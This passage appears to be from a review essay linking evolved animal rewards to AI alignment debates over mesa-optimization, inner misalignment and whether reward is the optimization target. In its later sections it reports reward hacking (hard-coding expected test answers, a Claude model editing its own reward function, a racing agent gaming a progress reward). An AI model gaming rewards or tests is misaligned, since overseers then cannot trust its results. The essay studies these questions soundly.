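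A sodium-starved rat goes straight to the salt lever, whereas a thirsty agent on the grid does not change its behavior immediately. This difference comes from how the agent learns, since the same reward function could produce an immediate change in an agent that remembered where the water was and what drinking does. Hunger on the grid is less like the animal drive than thirst is. A meal stops it for only one step, so an agent can eat ten times in a row and find the tenth meal as rewarding as the first.

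The evolved reward for food in Kanagawa and Doya's populations is a taste by these criteria. In their study of predators and prey, each agent's network received the agent's energy level as an input, so the agent could learn to forage differently when its energy was low. But the formula for reward left energy out, so hunger could not have evolved in the reward itself. A reward that faded as energy rose would also have had little advantage, because surplus energy helped agents survive and breed. We expect such a reward to evolve only if eating on a full stomach has some disadvantage, such as leaving less time for drinking or mating.

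By contrast, the foraging agent's reward for an action it has not taken lately behaves like an appetite. The reward falls when the agent takes the action and builds up again afterwards, but it does not reflect any lack in the agent's body. This fits White's objection that exploration meets no need of the tissues.

A more demanding experiment would give agents a continuous water level, make both extremes harmful, and allow the reward to be any function of that level. If selection for offspring then produced a reward that peaked at an intermediate level, the agents would have evolved the kind of set point that homeostatic theories currently assume.

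### Sweet water, electrodes and beer bottles

Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no energy. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats learned to run for it, which they took as evidence against Hull's theory because saccharin does not relieve hunger. Keramati and Gutkin explain this as a mistaken estimate, in which the animal predicts energy from the taste and the reward depends on that prediction, even though no energy arrives. Since the deficit stays the same, the next sip should be just as rewarding, unless the animal learns that the taste brings no energy.

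A reward for sweetness differs from fitness because sweetness itself adds nothing to survival or reproduction. However, a rat's liking for saccharin does not show that this reward reduces fitness. A laboratory rat with enough food loses only a little time by drinking saccharin, and a liking for sweet things helps wherever they usually contain sugar.

Very tasty food can also push an animal past its set point. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a constant T to the reward for each portion. When the drive is the squared deficit and a portion contains K units of energy, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/(2K). With T at 4 and K at 1, the animal behaves as if its set point were two units higher. Overeating could lead to obesity, but it would conflict with fitness only if it reduced the number of surviving offspring, which the model does not include.

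The clearest conflict between reward and fitness comes from electrical stimulation of the brain. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats only one hour a day in which to press a lever for food. When a second lever offered stimulation during that hour, some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed it so much that they starved. They would have survived if the current had not been rewarding. This resembles Metoyer's puzzles, in which agents could reset their needs without doing anything useful. In both cases, the conflict arose only because an experimenter added a shortcut that was absent while the reward was evolving.

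Similar conflicts occur outside the laboratory. Ecologists use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases where people change a habitat so quickly that a cue that once guided animals well now leads them to harm. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Australia that tried to mate with brown beer bottles, apparently because the glass resembled a large female. Mayflies lay eggs on asphalt roads, which reflect polarised light as water does, and the eggs die. These insects would leave more offspring if they ignored bottles and roads, so the outcome of their preferences conflicts with fitness. It is less certain that reward is involved, because an adult mayfly has very little time to learn, and an inherited response to polarised light would produce the same behaviour without reward.

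### Why adaptive stories are hard to test

We can easily invent a reason why a drive evolved, but an explanation that would have fit either result gets little support from the one we observe. For example, rats like sweetness, and we explain this by saying that sweet food contained energy. If they had disliked saccharin, we could have said that the dislike protected them from unfamiliar chemicals.

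Showing that a reward raised fitness requires comparing it with a different reward in the conditions under which it evolved. This takes only another run in a simulation, but researchers cannot give wild rats a different appetite for salt, return them to their ancestors' habitat and count their descendants over many generations. Measuring present-day reproduction is a poor substitute, especially for animals that now live in laboratories or cities.

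The simulated agents that evolved a liking for pitfalls show that a plausible explanation for an evolved reward can be misleading. Kanagawa and Doya could repeat the simulation to see whether the liking recurred, but a species evolves only once, so a reward that spread by chance can look just like one that selection favoured.

Experiments on living animals can still test whether a drive is inherited. The rats that approached the salt lever had never lacked sodium before, so they could not have learned that salt relieves the deficiency. This is strong evidence that they inherited the appetite. It does not show what advantage the appetite gave their ancestors, though wild animals often run short of sodium.

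If a liking for sweetness evolved because sugar provides energy, animals that never eat sugar should like sweetness less than animals that do. Cats eat almost only meat, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues reported that cats have a defective gene for part of the sweet receptor, which would explain their indifference to sugar. This fits the prediction, but the gene may have decayed simply because cats had no use for it. The finding therefore supports the idea that selection maintains a taste for sweetness in animals that eat sugar, but it does not show that the taste first evolved because sugar provides energy.

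## What evolved rewards show about training AI systems

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Many people in it treat human evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who want food, sex and company and who mostly do not care how common their genes become. By analogy, developers who train an AI system for one objective may get one that pursues a different objective.

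Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) put this in technical terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training searches for a neural network that scores well on the base objective, which programmers write. Sometimes the network it finds also searches, comparing possible plans by an objective of its own. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers don't write the mesa-objective, but after training it alone guides what the network does. The two objectives can favor the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterwards.

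In Hubinger and colleagues' illustration, fitness is the base objective and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. People plan for things they value, and when they do something new, such as deciding not to have children, they can do very badly in terms of fitness. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but they make their more careful arguments without it.

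Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on it more heavily in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases them as claiming that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other conditions from knowing what selection or training shaped it. On this view, someone who knew only how humans evolved could hardly have foreseen their taste for ice cream and sucralose, or their use of contraception.

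On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a liking for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented fast food and Oreos. A small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a large one when technology changed. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably will not last either, for the same reason. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a supplement on the book's website, he and Yudkowsky guess that AI systems are already acquiring odd impulses, a bit like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligent system could inherit mistaken goals from them.

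### Two gaps

Two separate steps lead from fitness to what a person wants. Selection built the reward circuits, and learning then produced each person's aims from those rewards. A mismatch can enter at either step, and AI training has a counterpart to each:

| | People | Reward-search experiments | AI trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for judging the result | Fitness | Fitness, such as meals eaten | What the developer intends |
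| Reward that drives learning | Sweet tastes, sex, company | The reward function the search found | The reward the developer supplies |
| What the learner comes to want | One person's aims | Not measured | The trained system's aims, if it has any |

The first gap is between the standard and the reward, and the second is between the reward and what the learner comes to want. In AI, Hubinger and colleagues call closing the first gap the outer alignment problem and closing the second the inner alignment problem. Their evolution example compares fitness directly with what adults want, so it covers both gaps.

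They also give an example in which only the second gap occurs. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that learned to seek doors would earn the same reward as one that learned to seek red things. If the developer then moved both agents to mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the door-seeking agent would still go to the doors, but the other would go to the red objects. The reward correctly expressed what the developer wanted, so the fault lies entirely in what the red-seeking agent learned.

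The experiments on evolved rewards concern the first gap. They show that selecting agents only for the number of meals they eat can produce a reward for something other than meals, and that agents with this reward may eat more as a result. So the fact that people want food and company rather than descendants is not evidence that selection failed. Wanting these things differs in form from wanting descendants, but for a learner with limited time and knowledge it may be the best way to leave them. The warning applies only when pursuing such wants leads to fewer descendants, as it may with contraception or a diet of Oreos.

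Some critics doubt that humans' evolved rewards conflict with fitness even in outcome. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done extremely well. But a large population does not rule out a conflict, which would exist if people with other available rewards would have left more descendants. Nobody can run that comparison, and the answer may differ between the past million years and the next hundred.

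We can learn little about the second gap from these experiments. Most of the learners were built to pursue their reward. The researchers recorded meals and reward weights, but they did not run the test that the maze example requires, which is to stop the learning, change the environment and watch what the agent goes for.

Even that test would be hard to interpret on the grid. Suppose an agent has learned to walk to the food in the north-east corner, and someone then switches off its learning and moves the food. The agent would still walk to the north-east corner, and we couldn't tell from its table of value estimates whether it "wants" the food or the corner.

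A taste for sugar is a built-in reward, so its closest counterpart in AI is a badly chosen reward function. The argument about sweet food uses this taste as evidence that a system trained to be helpful may not want to help, but that conclusion is mainly about what the system learns from its reward rather than how the reward was chosen.

How much evolved rewards show about AI training depends on how much of human motivation is innate. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, prefers to compare the genome to the code a programmer writes for a training run, and a lifetime of learning to the run itself. In a 2023 LessWrong answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he added that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function. He contrasted this view with that of Steven Pinker and others, who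 give learning within a lifetime a smaller role, and he placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Pinker's side. If that side is right, selection directly produces most of what people want, and there is less of a gap between what the evolved reward function rewards and what people learn to want.

### Pope's objection: training works on one level

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. He mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, but he applies the same reasoning to goals. Each brain starts afresh and makes, by his estimate, about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection slightly changes the mix of genes from one generation to the next. Selection can alter reward circuits and learning rules, but it doesn't correct a particular brain that is learning the wrong thing.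 AI developers mostly train one large network directly and can correct it as it learns.

Pope's second point is that people learn throughout their lives, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are the results of two separate training runs. People often describe humans instead as "trained" in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one. On his account, human history shows that the same learning process produces different wants in different environments, but not how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

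If Pope is right, the reward-search experiments model evolution well but ordinary AI training poorly, because they have the inner and outer levels he describes. Metoyer's puzzles also fit his second point. The agents that exploited the shortcut were new ones that had learned with it available, so they correspond to modern people rather than to an already trained system in unfamiliar surroundings. The experiments are more relevant when developers do search over reward functions, as Chang and colleagues do with a language model. Pope doubts that AI developers will ever put vastly more computation into the inner level than the outer one, as evolution did, because doing so would be inefficient.

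Two later essays develop his objection. peralice (2026), in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, points out that evolution produces genomes, while AI training produces the equivalent of a brain. A genome would have to specify in advance a brain that will care about an idea as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its upbringing. That may be impossible, so evolution's failure to do it is very weak evidence about training a brain directly. The comparable approach in AI would be to try to give a system the right goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody attempts.

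*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares AI training to dog breeding, because breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and the traits they favour. Developers can choose what to reward, but people cannot choose their own reward circuits, which sometimes reward cruelty and lying. Gradient descent, the usual training method, also adjusts every connection in a network using each example, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. According to the essay, dogs are only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might replace humanity with owners it liked better.

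*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* gives one of several answers from defenders of the analogy. It objects to Pope's claim that we should not cite evolution at all once we understand why something happened in evolution and see that the cause is absent from AI. That standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. This is a fair objection to Pope's most sweeping statement, but it does not show that AI training shares the cause.

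Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection and gradient descent differ, but do not find the differences comforting. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that humans came to love their friends because of particular features of natural selection, such as the need of hunter-gatherers to cooperate and find mates. Gradient descent lacks these features, so they think an AI is less likely than a human to end up kind. They therefore use the human case to argue that kindness is unusual, which depends on their account of how kindness evolved.

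In a comment on peralice's essay, a reader gives what seems to me the best defence, which doesn't rely on evolution. If a training process adjusts a very large network until it scores well, you can't tell from the score how the network achieves it, so you can't be confident about what it will do in new situations. Evolution is then just one example of a general problem. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues claimed in 2019, and peralice accepts a weak form of it, that a system's goals *can* differ from the criterion used to select it.

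The objections are therefore good reasons not to use human evolution to estimate how far an AI's goals will stray, but they do not show that the second gap is small. Hubinger and colleagues' maze could mislead an agent that learned on one level with constant correction, because no correction would distinguish doors from red things until the agent met a blue door. Both later essays conclude that experiments on trained AI systems are much better evidence than any analogy.

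### Turner's objection: reward is not the goal

Another worry is that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task unrewarded. If it were rewarded for eating pizza, it would rather get the reward without eating. Turner argues that we should not expect training to produce such agents. Reward changes a network by strengthening whatever processes led to it. An agent that got its reward by heading for pizza becomes more likely to head for pizza, and it may never form a concept of reward.

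This removes one frightening prediction but makes the second gap look normal. If reward only strengthens what came before it, the agent in the red-door maze may just as easily learn to head for red things. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* uses Turner's point to argue against the evolution analogy. It compares complaining that humans do not maximise genetic fitness to complaining that a language model does not try to maximise its reward in every situation, even though developers would not want it to.

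Turner limits his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not use a model of the world to plan. The foraging agents that Sorg and colleagues studied did plan, so by design they would give up worms for an activity that brought more reward. Their behaviour therefore neither supports nor refutes Turner's argument.

AI systems have since become known for "reward hacking", such as writing the expected answers to a test into a program instead of solving the problem. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner argues that finding an unintended way to score well does not show that a system values the score. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Similarly, Metoyer's agents need not have wanted reward for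 its own sake, since getting reward from the shortcut during training was enough for them to learn to use it.

In 2022, Turner thought agents were unlikely to start seeking reward early in training because they would not yet have learned what reward was. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them.

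### Should developers give an AI a different goal?

Sorg, Singh and Lewis draw almost the opposite lesson from evolved rewards. They argue that, because agents are often limited, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own and suit those limits. Researchers usually assume without discussion that an agent's goals should match its designer's. Sorg and colleagues write "goals (rewards)", as if the two were the same, but their experiments support the advice only for rewards. They also admit that choosing such goals gives the designer a harder problem.

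Engineers often follow this advice. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reviews several well-known game-playing systems. The Go program that DeepMind reported in 2016 received only a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. For the team game Dota, OpenAI built the reward from many signals that experts thought led to winning. An agent rewarded only for the result learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through training.

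Sony's racing program shows both the benefit and the danger of rewarding progress toward a goal. Its engineers rewarded the agent for progress around the track, which gave it useful feedback from the start. But if an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a crash, so the engineers had to add a reward for overtaking. They could correct the problem because they could watch the agent race and change the reward.

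Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how people who design reward functions, or provide the judgments used to train them, tend to mix what they ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. The thirst penalty on the hungry-thirsty grid is an example of this mixing, since water there is only a means to food. The penalty helped because the search had tested it in worlds where water led to food at a reasonable distance.

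By a rough calculation, the reward function would stop helping if the food were about 25 steps from the water. The food was never more than 15 steps away. At that distance, an agent gets about 2.1 meals per drink, which add about 1.15 to its reward, and the thirst penalty subtracts about 0.35. If new agents had the same reward function on a larger grid, with the food 25 steps away, they would reach it before becoming thirsty only 7 percent of the time and would get about 0.7 meals per drink. Those meals would add about 0.40, and the penalty would subtract 0.41.

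An agent that maximised this reward would therefore stay at the water and never eat, while one that maximised meals would keep making the trip. These figures ignore failed moves, the difficulty of learning such a long route, and discounting, which would make staying at the water slightly more attractive. Only the distance has changed, not the reward function or what counts as fitness, and the original search never tested that distance. The same thing happens in evolutionary traps, such as the beer bottles that attract jewel beetles.

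A change in the agent can have the same effect. In Sorg's world of worms and fish, the best reward for agents with fairly short lives penalised eating fish. If a designer lengthened their lives but kept the reward, they would still avoid fish, which would then be by far the more valuable food. This matters for AI because developers keep making their systems more capable. The risk that a separate reward leads to unwanted behaviour does not shrink as an agent's limits disappear, even though, by Sorg and colleagues' reasoning, the reward's benefit does.

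Their advice is therefore sound for a limited agent in conditions the designer can test, provided the designer rechecks the reward whenever the agent or its environment changes. It is much riskier for a system that will act in untested conditions. Rewarding only the final goal avoids treating means as ends, but it can make learning very slow. It also doesn't address the second gap, because even with a perfect reward, the agent in the red-door maze could learn to seek red things.

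Some researchers hope to copy the brain's rewards instead. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) list inferring the brain's reward functions among several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They warn that a naive copy would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths, and they recommend copying only selected properties. If Pope and Byrnes are right about learning, an AI with a copied reward would also need something like a human upbringing, because the same reward circuits produce different wants in different surroundings.
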